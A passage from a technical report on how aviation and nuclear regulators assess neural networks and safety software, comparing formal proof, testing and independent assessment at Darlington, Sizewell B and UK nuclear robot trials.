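MLEAP compared three approaches to assessing robustness. Statistical methods measure performance over a large test set, formal methods prove properties, and empirical methods, such as field trials, rely partly on expert judgement. Galibert and colleagues rated formal methods suitable for assessing the stability of a trained network, and the only suitable approach for reachability, meaning which states a system can get into over time. They thought training algorithms were probably still too large for proof. They found that most properties developers could verify were local, except for some networks with few inputs. Most of the tools were academic, but a few industrial products were starting to appear.

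Verification methods trade precision against the size of network they can handle. Exact methods such as Reluplex may have to check a number of cases that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Abstract interpretation copes with much larger networks, but its ranges can be too wide, as in the two-unit example, and the excess tends to grow from layer to layer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of tools for aircraft collision avoidance that found none that was both scalable and complete (able to settle every question given enough time). MLEAP recommended combining methods. In November 2026 Ladner and colleagues still called neural network verification an open problem.

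#### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, favour avoiding the problem with what they call a safety net. Engineers compare the network with the original collision avoidance table in advance and store every entry where the two disagree. In flight, a small program checks these stored entries first and uses the network only if it finds no match.

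An earlier study divided a simplified version of the horizontal problem into 304,000 boxes and used proof tools to check whether the network's advice matched the table throughout each box. Any box the tools could not confirm went into the store, so an inconclusive proof used some memory but did not make the system less safe. Christensen and colleagues instead checked the network by running it on every point of a grid. Their best networks reproduced at least 97% of the table, and the complete systems were between ten and nearly a thousand times smaller than the original tables.

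This gives exact agreement at every grid point, which few proofs about networks can match, but inputs between the points need a separate argument. The tests used simplified tables, and the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger. Agreement with a table also doesn't show that the table's advice is safe, and Jeannin and colleagues had found unsafe advice in the table for crewed aircraft. Christensen and colleagues believe that their design goes beyond what EASA requires, but EASA has not endorsed their reading of its guidance.

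### From research into rules

EASA set out its objectives in a concept paper, whose 283-page second issue came out in March 2024. It covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The paper is guidance, but EASA can apply its objectives to a real application through special conditions and Certification Review Items, which also record agreed departures from older standards. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency had already done so for several companies and expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. They say EASA was still exploring formal methods as an acceptable means of compliance.

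The agency began turning this guidance into rules in November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The public had three months to comment. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Such a notice is not binding until EASA adopts a final version. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still took the agency's requirements from the concept paper.

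An industry standard is supposed to supply the detail. SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe set up a joint committee in 2019, and its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), examined whether existing standards suited machine learning. The committee then drafted a new standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to comments in August 2025. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but Christensen and colleagues still called the standard "forthcoming" two months after that date. Once it is published, the FAA and EASA would each still have to recognise it, as they did with DO-178C.

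The FAA has taken a different route. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a strategy and doesn't set detailed certification rules. The agency intends to use existing processes wherever they work, start with less critical functions and learn from real applications. At first, it plans to approve only "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and not "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written to inform the FAA, includes formal methods among the relevant evidence but doesn't specify how much evidence would be sufficient.

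The FAA's clearest decision so far concerns another Collins product, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, the conditions it was designed for, and its training data and process, along with test results showing that it met its requirements. Collins and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. Bezzecchi and two colleagues do not mention a proof among the evidence. One of them, Cofer, had led Collins's work on formal methods for years, so they would have had good reason to mention a proof if there had been one.

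Collins probably didn't need a proof. The network was at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. Cofer explains that at this level a developer tests the software against its requirements and doesn't have to rule out unintended functions. A proof would be most valuable at levels A and B, where tests cannot demonstrate the required reliability. But EASA initially accepts no machine learning component at those levels, and the first edition of the joint standard covers only levels C and D. Developers therefore have the least incentive to offer a proof for the networks that regulators will currently approve.

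The FAA has also criticised the draft standard for focusing on how a developer builds a network instead of evaluating the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for several measurable characteristics, including sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. A stability proof would be direct evidence about sensitivity, so the FAA's approach may suit proof better than a standard based on the development process.

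Cofer thinks small networks could be approved even at level A if they have only a few numerical inputs with known limits. Developers would have to show that the networks have no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He gives ACAS Xu as an example of a system where this might be feasible, although it could work without a network and using one only saves memory. Airlines and manufacturers have more to gain from networks that interpret camera images, for instance to land an aircraft. Those are the hardest to verify because they are very large and nobody has written a precise specification of what a runway looks like.

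## Reactor shutdown software: regulators who asked for both

Aviation authorities are still deciding how much weight to give a proof about a neural network. Around 1990, nuclear regulators in Canada and Britain faced a similar question about conventional software whose failure could lead to a major accident. The software ran automatic protection systems, not robots. These systems monitor pressure, temperature and other measurements, and shut the reactor down if the readings become dangerous. Both regulators wanted mathematical analysis of the code as well as tests, and the British case led to a rule that UK nuclear inspectors still use.

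### Darlington

In 1982 the electricity company Ontario Hydro decided that computers would make all the shutdown decisions at its Darlington power station. Canada's regulator at the time, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), agreed, although nobody in Canada had licensed such a system before. According to Kelly's *Parnas Tables*, the station had two independent shutdown systems, one with 7,000 lines of Fortran and the other with 13,000 lines of Pascal. Engineers designed them differently to make a shared mistake less likely.

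In 1987 the AECB raised concerns about the shutdown software. Asmis, who traces the regulation of such software back to Darlington, writes that regulators need evidence that a program meets its requirements and does nothing unsafe. Showing that it does nothing unsafe requires analysing the code, because tests cover only selected inputs. The AECB also doubted the documentation, so checking the code against it would not have been enough.

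The AECB's assessment followed a method based partly on the work of the computer scientist David Parnas, which *Documentation for safety critical software* describes. Engineers write the requirements as tables, and inspectors work out from the code what it actually does and put that in tables too. Then they compare the two. Suppose the shutdown signal must turn on when a pressure reading is 100 or more, turn off when it is 95 or less, and otherwise stay as it was (the figures are invented). A programmer writes code that turns the signal on above 100 and off below 95:

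| Pressure reading | Required signal | Signal from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | On | On |
| Exactly 100 | On | Unchanged |
| Between 95 and 100 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Exactly 95 | Off | Unchanged |
| Below 95 | Off | Off |

Tests at 90, 97 and 105 would all pass, but the table shows two disagreements. At exactly 100, the reactor could keep running when it should shut down. Gaps are also easy to see because the rows must cover every possible reading exactly once.

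Kelly calls Darlington the first large-scale use of formal verification in Canada. The method was expensive, and it was closer to a very disciplined inspection than to a computer-checked proof. Ontario Hydro applied it only after the regulator's concerns had become serious. *Proceedings of the Digital Systems Reliability and Nuclear Safety Workshop*, by Wallace, Cuthill and colleagues, summarises a 1993 US workshop at which Paul Joannou of Ontario Hydro discussed the licensing. He said the industry needed cheaper ways to analyse software, and that one problem had been the lack of an accepted definition of "good enough" software.

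The first licence came in 1990, three years after the AECB raised its concerns. The regulator gave Ontario Hydro several years for further work, according to *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (2011), and the company redesigned the software of both systems. According to Lawford and Wassyng, engineers wrote the new requirements and design as tables, and custom tools turned these into theorems for PVS, the theorem prover that NASA used to compare definitions of "well clear". PVS verified that the design met most of the functional requirements, and a separate comparison of tables was used to check the code against the design.

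Testing remained part of the evidence. After this experience, Ontario Hydro and the reactor designer Atomic Energy of Canada Limited developed standards that cover systematic tests, statistically valid random tests, audits and independent verification.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a power station on the English coast, had a computer-based primary protection system and a hard-wired secondary one. In 1989 a minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary one against the "less unlikely" faults (Hansard, 1989). The primary system ran identical copies of its software on four redundant channels. This redundancy helps if a component breaks, but a programming mistake would be present in all four copies. According to Virus Bulletin (1993), the software had more than 100,000 lines, which is five times as many as both Darlington systems together.

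The regulator was the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), whose work ONR now does. It would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, load fuel until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system, as a minister explained in Hansard (1990). *Software-based protection for Sizewell B*, by two NII inspectors (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992), presented the "special case procedure" that the NII had developed for judging such software. The usual ways of showing reliability did not work for software, so the operator had to build a case from several lines of evidence, known as "legs".

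*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), produced by an official study group, is the best public account of that evidence. The account is not fully independent of the regulator, because Hunns attended the group as an observer and Wainwright was its technical secretary.

#### Analysing the code

Nuclear Electric did its own assessment of the software, putting in about as much effort as the developer had. The assessors used different techniques from the developer's, and part of their work became one of the legs.

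MALPAS, one of the tools used on the software, works out the conditions under which a program takes each path through a piece of code and what happens to the outputs on that path. This is much the same information as in a Parnas table, but a tool extracts it. MALPAS can also look for differences between the code and a mathematical specification that an analyst supplies. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System Software* (Ward, 1993) describes this analysis, which came after the programmers had written the code.

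The analysis covered the source code, but the reactor's computers ran machine code stored in memory chips. Ward cites a 1992 paper in which two Nuclear Electric engineers showed that the source code and the contents of the chips were equivalent. Airbus later closed the same gap between source code and machine code by analysing the compiler's output.

#### Testing and the claimed failure probability

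A protection system is idle nearly all the time, so engineers measure its reliability as the probability that it fails when needed. To show with 99% confidence that this probability is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 4,600 tests without a failure, because 0.999^4,600 is about 1%. For one in 10,000, the tester needs about 46,000.

At Sizewell B, each dynamic test took an average of about five minutes, so a single test rig running day and night would need 16 days for 4,600 tests and 160 days for 46,000. Littlewood and colleagues thought that testing might justify a claim of about one failure in 10,000 demands, at considerable expense, but that claims orders of magnitude stronger were completely infeasible. Testing for a claim of one in ten million would take the same rig more than 430 years.

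The simulator also has to produce each type of event as often as it would happen in a real plant, and somebody has to judge every result correctly. If the system behaves unexpectedly in a test, the cause may be a fault in the software, in the simulator or in the predicted answer. Until engineers know which, they can't count the test as a success. An appendix on the regulator's approach in the same 1998 report was more cautious than the study group. It said that no method of dynamic testing was yet well enough proven to settle a reliability figure.

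In 1991 the NII had judged that software that fully satisfied the special case procedure could be treated as having a failure probability below one in 10,000. It did not think anyone could practicably demonstrate a probability as low as one in 100,000, partly because formal methods were not yet ready for industrial use on that scale. The plant turned out to need a failure probability of only one in 1,000 from its primary system, and one in 10,000 from its secondary system. If the two fail independently, both will fail once in ten million demands.

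Only the primary system protected against the rarer faults. This can be reasonable, because if a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands, the reactor faces that fault unprotected about once in ten million years. With a fault that occurs once in ten years, that would happen about once in 10,000 years, so a backup matters much more. The argument depends on estimating the frequency of rare faults correctly and on the software being as reliable as claimed.

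#### The public dispute

The British Computer Society doubted that the software was reliable enough. In an open letter to the NII, reported by The Independent, the society called it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines and pointed to gaps in the evidence. It made seven recommendations for the software and suggested upgrading the backup system. Some members of an advisory committee also worried that the backup did not cover every possible fault, and the NII asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending it as a "prudent" measure. A company spokesman told The Independent that the backup was adequate and that Nuclear Electric would meet its legal duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable.

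The dispute reached Parliament. By January 1993, a minister had received six letters from MPs about the software, and his officials had answered about 300 printed postcards (Hansard, 1993). In March, another parliamentary answer gave the NII's view that the society's letter raised no safety issues beyond those already being dealt with (Hansard, 1993).

The critics' concern about the program's length was reasonable. Littlewood and colleagues later concluded that people must assume even surprisingly small programs contain design faults. But the accepted safety case claimed only that the program would fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which a program with faults can still achieve. The study group considered the exercise very expensive for such a modest level of reliability.

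### The rule of two legs

An early public statement of the NII's position, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, called for excellent production, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing. By 2008, the regulator's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), had organised these demands into two legs. The current edition, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) (NS-TAST-GD-046), is due for review in December 2026.

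The rule comes from principle ESS.27 in ONR's safety assessment principles. Where a safety system depends heavily on software, the principle asks for "compliance with appropriate standards and practices throughout the software development lifecycle". The explanatory text and the guide divide the evidence as follows:

- **Production excellence** means that the developer followed current standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. If inspectors find weaknesses in this process, the operator has to compensate for them with further work.
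- **Independent confidence-building** means that a team independent of the suppliers checks the finished software, preferably by different methods. It also examines the specification, the development process and the adequacy of the tests.

Both legs can include proof and testing. They differ in who produces the evidence and when. For example, a developer might prove its code correct during production, and an independent team might then run thousands of random tests on the finished system, though they could also swap methods.

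The guide also limits double counting. An operator that uses a technique to make up for a weakness in production can reuse it for confidence-building only in a suitably different form, such as with another tool. Strength in one leg may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but "both legs need to be sound". This is stricter than DO-333, under which a proof can replace a whole category of tests.

The second leg also checks the first. If independent assessors find many faults, the operator must correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system is adequate. Fixing only the reported faults would not explain why the developer's own checks missed them or show what else those checks missed.

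For the most critical systems, ONR expects rigorous analysis of the source code. It also expects engineers to translate the machine code into a form they can compare with the specification, and mentions mathematical proof of equivalence as one way to make the comparison. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but says the case for the software should rest mainly on other evidence. It still considers one in 10,000 the lowest failure probability that can be justified for a single computer-based safety system, although it leaves room for a stronger claim if methods improve.

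The number of tests depends on the confidence required. For a failure probability of one in 10,000, the guide gives 46,000 failure-free tests at 99% confidence but only about 7,000 at 50%, which may be enough for a best estimate in a model of overall plant risk. Each test must start with the system in the same state. According to the guide, the method is suitable only for systems that respond to occasional demands, so it does not suit controllers that act continuously, as robot controllers usually do.

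The British approach still combines formal proof and testing at Hinkley Point C, now under construction. The engineering company Atkins planned to analyse the plant's protection software with MALPAS, and Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* called this the largest formal proof yet with that tool. In March 2024 inspectors visited the German factory where the supplier was testing the system, and ONR (2024) noted that testing "plays a significant role in the safety justification".

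### What other regulators agreed

*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026) is the joint position of ONR and ten other regulators and technical organisations, from nine countries in all. It is a consensus document and does not bind any country. It uses "shall" for requirements that all members support and "should" for practices that most support. The United States regulator, the NRC, is not a member, but it has taken part in meetings and republished the 2022 edition with its own appendices.

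The members agree that a safety case should draw on evidence about the finished product, the development process and the competence of the people involved. A formal method should get credit only for the specific evidence it produces. The developer must document the method's limits and show that somebody has already used it successfully on a comparable system. Requiring a precedent protects regulators from untried techniques, but it makes the first use of any new method hard to justify.

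Independent assessors must examine the final version of the software, using different tools from the developer's where practicable. If they have to use the developer's tools, they must explain why and try to apply them differently. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software believes its positions still apply to robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence in nuclear power plants.

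### Why ask for both, and the problem of shared mistakes

The argument for combining evidence is that different methods miss different faults. A test on the real hardware may expose a compiler error or faulty sensor that a proof about source code would miss, while the proof covers rare inputs that nobody tested. Littlewood and colleagues cite evidence that different ways of reviewing software catch different types of fault. They add that separate arguments can protect a safety case when the reasoning or assumptions in one of them are wrong.

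Using both analysis and testing gives less protection if they miss the same faults. Suppose each has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If these chances are independent, both methods miss it only 1% of the time. But suppose that in 5% of cases the fault is a mistake in the requirements, which neither method can detect because both compare the software with those requirements. If each method's overall chance of missing the fault is still 10%, both miss it just over 5% of the time, so adding the second method only roughly halves the risk.

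The Warsaw accident shows that a shared mistake of this kind is plausible, since the braking requirement itself was wrong for that landing. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs suggests that people can also make the same mistakes without sharing a document, because some problems are hard for everyone. But experiments on programs do not show how often a proof and a set of tests will miss the same fault. In 1998 the study group said that people still had only an intuitive idea of what it means for evidence to be independent, and called for work to make that idea precise.

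The two-leg rule addresses part of this problem by having the independent team question the specification itself. Assessors who are more independent of the developer are less likely to adopt its assumptions or give in to commercial pressure, but the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software points out that they may lack the information and familiarity they need to find faults.

ONR relies on judgement rather than asking operators to combine the two legs into one probability, and it limits the reliability they can claim for any one computer system. If a dangerous plant needs more protection than that limit allows, ONR normally expects a second safety system made from simple hardware, as at Sizewell B. It may accept two different computer systems instead, but only after examining each case, because it considers the independence of two complex programs an open question despite significant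 research.

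## UK nuclear robots and the regulator's co-written principles

A robot that cuts up radioactive waste acts continuously, unlike the shutdown software at Darlington and Sizewell B, so it is poorly suited to statistical testing. ONR has discussed such robots with operators and academics since at least 2018, and three of its staff helped write a white paper that recommends formal methods. But in its accounts of its AI trials and of the robots at Sellafield, ONR describes strong walls, independent checks and human control, and does not report accepting any safety case because of a proof.

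### ONR's message to robot developers

ONR presented slides titled *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* at a workshop in Manchester in September 2018. It supported using robots to reduce the risk to workers. It thought developers could show that robots were safe under the existing framework, so it announced no special rules for them.

ONR ranks safety measures by how little they depend on people behaving well. Removing the hazard ranks first, followed by substituting something less dangerous, engineered safeguards, instructions (the slides' example is "Don't go near the robot!"), and protective clothing. A wall that the arm cannot break therefore ranks above a rule telling the operator not to hit the wall.

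ONR also expects developers to separate control from protection. In the slides' first design, a single computer reads the arm's angle and drives its motor, so one fault could disable both the controller and its safety limit. The final design has a separate protection chip with its own torque sensors and brakes.

For safety software, ONR repeated its two-leg rule. It gave static analysis and statistical testing as examples of independent checks, but did not mention formal proof. Its worked example was a hypothetical crane lifting waste out of an old silo. If the grab dug a crater in the waste, trapped hydrogen could escape suddenly and ignite. Three safeguards protect against this, and ONR's classes limit how much an operator can claim for each:

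| Safeguard | Class | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation that needs no power | 1 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Argon gas, which stops hydrogen from igniting | 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Programmable limit on the grab's depth | 3 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |

If the safeguards fail independently, all three will fail together at most one time in a million. The depth limit may contribute only a factor of ten to that figure. ONR put this limit in the lowest class because it was programmable and the most complex of the three, so a proof of its software would strengthen the smallest claim in the safety case.

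ONR's confidence in its framework was mostly justified. In a 2021 study for ONR, the safety consultancy Adelard found the regulator's principles strong but thought the supporting guidance would need interpretation before anyone could apply it to machine learning.

### Four robots and their safeguards

A second workshop, in April 2019, looked at real machines. ONR sent six people, and four nuclear organisations each brought a case study. Luckcuck (2019), in *Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics*, describes them:

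| Organisation | Task | What the machine does by itself | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Atomic Energy Authority | Maintaining the inside of the JET fusion reactor while it is off | Returns its arms to a home position | Operators control the arms from outside the reactor |
| National Nuclear Laboratory | Cutting radioactive material with a laser | Plans a path between points the operator chooses | Interlocks keep people out, and the laser works only when aimed at a reinforced plate |
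| Sellafield | Cutting contaminated waste with a laser | Plans the cuts from a scan and can carry them all out | A "fuse curtain" cuts the power if the laser strays |
| Atomic Weapons Establishment | Handling radioactive material in a sealed box | Nothing, because an operator controls every movement | Planned limits on access to the box |

Participants mostly suggested using demonstrations to show that these machines were safe. An operator might show that the containment survives a blow from the arm, or run a movement plan in simulation. Luckcuck objected that each demonstration covers only one set of possible behaviours. Most operators, however, made no safety claim for the software and assumed that it would fail.

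That assumption is sensible where the wall can survive the arm's hardest blow, because nobody then has to work out every reason the software might cause one. But a traditional glovebox, a sealed box with built-in gloves, only has to withstand human strength, and a robot arm can be much stronger. A robot that breaks down inside can also force people back into the hazard it was meant to keep them away from. Even a correct plan can become dangerous, because heat and other forces can warp the inside of a fusion reactor and move a wall into space that the robot's map shows as empty.

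The participants also said that some people believed nuclear operators did not want autonomous robots and ONR would not readily permit them. Luckcuck thought these perceptions had held back even partly autonomous machines until very recently.

### The 2021 white paper

After the workshops, three academics and three ONR staff set out their advice to developers in *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues, 2021), which they described as an addition to existing standards. The RAIN Hub, a research programme on robotics and AI for the nuclear industry, published the paper. It is guidance for discussion and not an ONR requirement, so following it does not guarantee that ONR will accept a safety case.

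The principles recommend formal methods where practicable, partly because physical tests of robots can be dangerous early on, take a long time to set up, and cannot cover every situation. In a radioactive cell, a failed test could also leave a contaminated robot that nobody can safely reach.

Simulation avoids some of these problems. Luckcuck and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a fairly crude simulator to reproduce 32 of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which bugs to look for, so the result does not show that the simulator would have found them first. The experiment also did not cover any bugs that the field test missed.

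#### Making the methods check each other

Their main suggestion is "corroborative" verification, which Matt Webster and colleagues had described in 2020. A developer uses proof, simulation and physical tests on the same robot and compares the results. If the results disagree, at least one is wrong, and the developer improves the evidence by finding out which.

Suppose a robot arm must stop before it reaches a wall (all the figures are invented). It moves at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and slows at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 5 centimetres before braking and about 6 while braking, so the developer can prove that a 15-centimetre buffer zone is enough. But in simulation, the arm sometimes needs 18 centimetres when it carries a heavy tool. Either the braking rate used in the proof is too high or the simulator models the tool incorrectly. A physical test shows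 that the loaded arm slows at only 1 metre per second squared. The developer corrects the model, widens the buffer zone to 20 centimetres and repeats the proof.

A shared mistake, such as a wrong drawing of the cell, can invalidate the comparison, as it can under the two-leg rule. The approach does not require an independent team, although the two-leg rule does.

Few developers would have the resources to do all this for every component. Luckcuck and colleagues advise them to use the strongest methods on the parts that matter most to safety. For a glovebox robot, these would include the parts that limit the arm's speed and force, but probably not the software that records how long each task takes. This makes proof more practical, because the developer does not have to verify the whole robot.

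#### A governor between the network and the motors

Some useful components, such as a neural network that recognises objects, are too hard to analyse in this way. The authors advise against connecting such a component directly to the motors. Its output should go through a "governor", a runtime monitor like NASA's Safeguard that blocks unsafe commands and may need its own hardware.

Suppose the network identifies an object and proposes how hard to grip it, and the governor blocks any force above 50 newtons. A developer can prove, without knowing how the network works, that no command above that limit reaches the motors. As with Safeguard, changes to the more complex component do not invalidate the proof.

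But the governor cannot identify the object. If the network misclassifies a glass bottle as a steel can and outputs a command of 40 newtons, the governor will let the command through and the bottle may break. A tighter limit would protect the bottle but might make the robot drop the can.

Adelard examined this problem in a later study for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). If a conventional program could work out the right answer for every input, the developer could use that program instead of the AI. A governor is therefore most useful where safe limits are much easier to define than correct behaviour. Adelard also pointed out that a random number generator could stay within safe limits, so the operator must separately show that the AI does its job better than the alternatives.

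The white paper also retains physical protection. It recommends that developers use existing barriers when they first introduce autonomy, keep remote control as a backup, and avoid systems that go on learning in service unless they are absolutely necessary. It would allow people near a robot only after the developer had shown that the robot could not harm them under any circumstances, including failures. It is hard to see how the developer of a powerful robot arm could meet that condition with software evidence alone.

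### Proving the decisions of a glovebox robot

Michael Fisher, one of the academic authors, had already proposed a way to decide which parts of an autonomous system need which evidence. The framework that he, Mascardi and other colleagues published in 2020 divides the system into three layers:

- **Reactions** are the low-level controls that keep an arm steady or make it follow a path. Engineers can assess them with established control theory and tests.
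- **Rules** are the behaviours that regulations or operating procedures require. Developers can write them explicitly and use model checking, as Webster's team did with the Rules of the Air.
- **Principles** guide the system when the rules conflict or do not cover the situation.

The framework is a research proposal, and no regulator has to follow it. An invented example of a robot in a sealed box shows how it would apply. A decision component can order the robot's arm to work, stop or retreat to its home position. It has two rules: stop if the force sensor reports contact with the wall, and retreat if the link to the human operator fails. If both happen, the component acts on the more recent one. The safety property is that the component never orders a movement while a contact report is active.

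The component can give three orders, the sensor either reports contact or does not, and the link is either working or broken, which gives 12 states. A model checker would soon find a violation in which the arm touches the wall and the component orders it to stop, but then the link fails and the component orders it to retreat, which could drag the arm along the wall. A tester who tried each fault separately would have missed this, because the component responds correctly to each fault on its own.

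Allowing a retreat only when there is no contact report makes the safety property hold in every reachable state. But if the operator also requires the arm always to return home after losing its link, the model checker will find that the arm can stay against the wall forever. No ordering of the rules can satisfy both requirements while the contact report lasts. The model checker cannot settle this conflict, so somebody has to decide, in the principles layer, whether it is worse to risk damaging the wall or to send people in to recover the arm.

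The proof would provide only one piece of evidence for the claim that radioactive material cannot escape through a broken wall:

| What the operator has to show | Likely evidence |
|---|---|
| The component never orders a movement during a contact report | Model checking |
| The running program behaves like the model | Code analysis and tests |
| The sensor reports every dangerous contact | Tests on the real arm |
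| The arm stops soon enough after the order | Braking measurements |
| The wall survives the hardest blow the arm can deliver | Structural calculations and impact tests |

If the operator can show the last point for every possible fault, the claim about the wall no longer depends on the other four. The proof would still help prevent damage and reduce how often people had to recover a stuck arm, but ONR could accept the claim without it. If the wall might break, all the other evidence becomes essential.

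Anderson and Dennis developed a fuller safety case, also for a hypothetical robot, in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023). They offered it as a basis for discussion among site operators, ONR, industry and academics, and ONR did not have to accept or reject it.

### The robots working at Sellafield

By March 2023, robots were working at Sellafield, a nuclear site in Cumbria that is being decommissioned. ONR's *Innovative use of robots and unmanned aerial vehicles at Sellafield* describes drones that inspect buildings inside and out, so that workers no longer have to climb to dangerous heights. Robots had also collected data from cells that people could not enter, and had moved material to where other equipment could process it. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for the clean-up, wanted to halve, by 2030, the number of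 high-hazard decommissioning tasks that people carry out directly.

ONR supported these deployments and discussed the technical problems with Sellafield in advance. According to Paolo Picca, ONR's robotics lead for the site, the two organisations overcame several "perceived blockers" by clarifying what the regulator expected. The stand-off Luckcuck had described was therefore at least partly a misunderstanding.

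ONR does not describe the evidence in the safety cases, and it mentions neither formal proof nor any particular test results. It does refer to workers controlling robots and drones, so the safety claim probably rested largely on human control and distance from people, although Sellafield may have used other evidence that ONR did not mention. These deployments show that ONR will allow useful robots on a hazardous site, but not what it would accept for a robot that makes its own decisions.

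### Assuming that the AI will fail

ONR and the Environment Agency explored that question in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies work through a proposed use of new technology before anyone applies for permission. One of the two test cases was a robot handling highly radioactive material in a glovebox. Participants considered both an operator working the arms while AI helped prevent collisions and an autonomous robot with a person supervising from a distance. Adelard wrote mock safety cases for them to examine.

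The participants did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component. They expected rigorous testing to be essential but possibly not sufficient. According to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, they concluded that where a failure would have serious consequences, the operator should set the AI's probability of failure to 1, which means the rest of the system has to be safe even if the AI always does the wrong thing.

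This makes a large difference to the design. Suppose a separate device limits the arm's force and fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed (again, the figures are invented). If the operator could show that the AI makes a dangerous movement only once in ten years, the arm would hit the wall at full force about once in 10,000 years. If the operator must instead assume a dangerous movement every day, that would happen about once in three years. The design would then need either a far more reliable device or a wall that can survive the blow.

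The group's main engineering change was to replace the glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force that a faulty arm might exert. It also considered weaker arms, and conventional software that would check the robot's movements one at a time, much like the white paper's governor. If the AI failed, the system should automatically enter a safe state and give the operator time to think, because a person who had to take control within a second would be a poor safeguard.

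Participants wanted developers to fix the AI's algorithm before use and control any later changes. Even a fixed system could behave differently if its motors aged or the lighting changed, so developers might have to run some of their usual factory tests on site. The group thought a system that kept learning was unlikely to be justifiable for any safety function.

The pilot was a discussion of mock cases. Its findings are not formal regulatory positions, and ONR did not license a robot as a result. The Environment Agency expects the work to contribute to its future regulation of AI, according to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023).

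### Shared principles and a second trial

In September 2024 the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI. They recommend using existing engineering principles where relevant, considering how people will work with the system, and managing it throughout its life. They also sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has, which distinguishes a robot that suggests a movement to an operator from one that carries it out alone.

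The regulators warn that people may trust AI too little or too much. An operator who has watched a robot work correctly for a year may stop paying attention and no longer be an effective backup. The regulators suggest conventional software safeguards and better training as possible remedies. Their caution is useful because human control is often the alternative to proof.

The principles are more optimistic than the sandbox about AI learning while in use. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes the regulators as saying that AI could be "dynamically retrained" to benefit from new information. The two views are compatible if developers retrain the AI offline and check each version before using it. The principles are high-level and do not specify how much proof or testing a particular robot would need.

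ONR ran a second sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026, with more detailed examples from industry. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes AI for inspecting welds and for characterising nuclear waste. All the systems would stay fixed after training, and the targets were statistical:

- For weld radiographs, the target was to detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. A system that found all of 29 representative defects would meet it, because one with a detection rate of only 90% would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. Finding suitable examples may be difficult, since good manufacturing produces few defects. A radiographer would review every weld that the AI flagged but only a sample of those it cleared.
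- For radioactive sludge, the AI would judge how runny the material was from video of falling drops. The preliminary target was to get at least two drops right out of every three. A qualified person would make the final decision about how much to put in each container.
- For sorting solid waste, the AI recognised about 80% of the items it was looking for. A conventional gamma detector would check the items it picked out. That should catch wrong choices, but items the AI overlooked would need another safeguard.

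ONR found no fundamental reason why these ideas would be incompatible with its rules, but said each would still have to meet the safety requirements once it was designed in detail. ONR (2026) also stressed that an independent regulatory team would make any future decision. As in the first trial, the proposed protection came from people and independent checks, not from a proof about the AI.

In its 2026 study, Adelard concluded that an AI component could not yet be as reliable as conventional software. It thought a fully autonomous system was likely to be acceptable only if it had no effect on safety or if something external limited what it could do, such as an enclosed space around a robot. An operator might also justify some remaining risk from the AI if the robot removed a greater risk to workers.

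Strong enclosures are easier to provide in a new building than in an old one. The 2023 sandbox participants recognised that some of their safeguards would be difficult to add to existing plants. Many of the places where robots would be most useful are old and contaminated. A formally proved governor could matter more in these places because the operator might not be able to strengthen the enclosure. ONR's usual limit on reliability claims for a single computer system would still apply to the governor, so a more dangerous task would also need another safeguard.

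## The US road safety agency and the proposed mathematical driving rules

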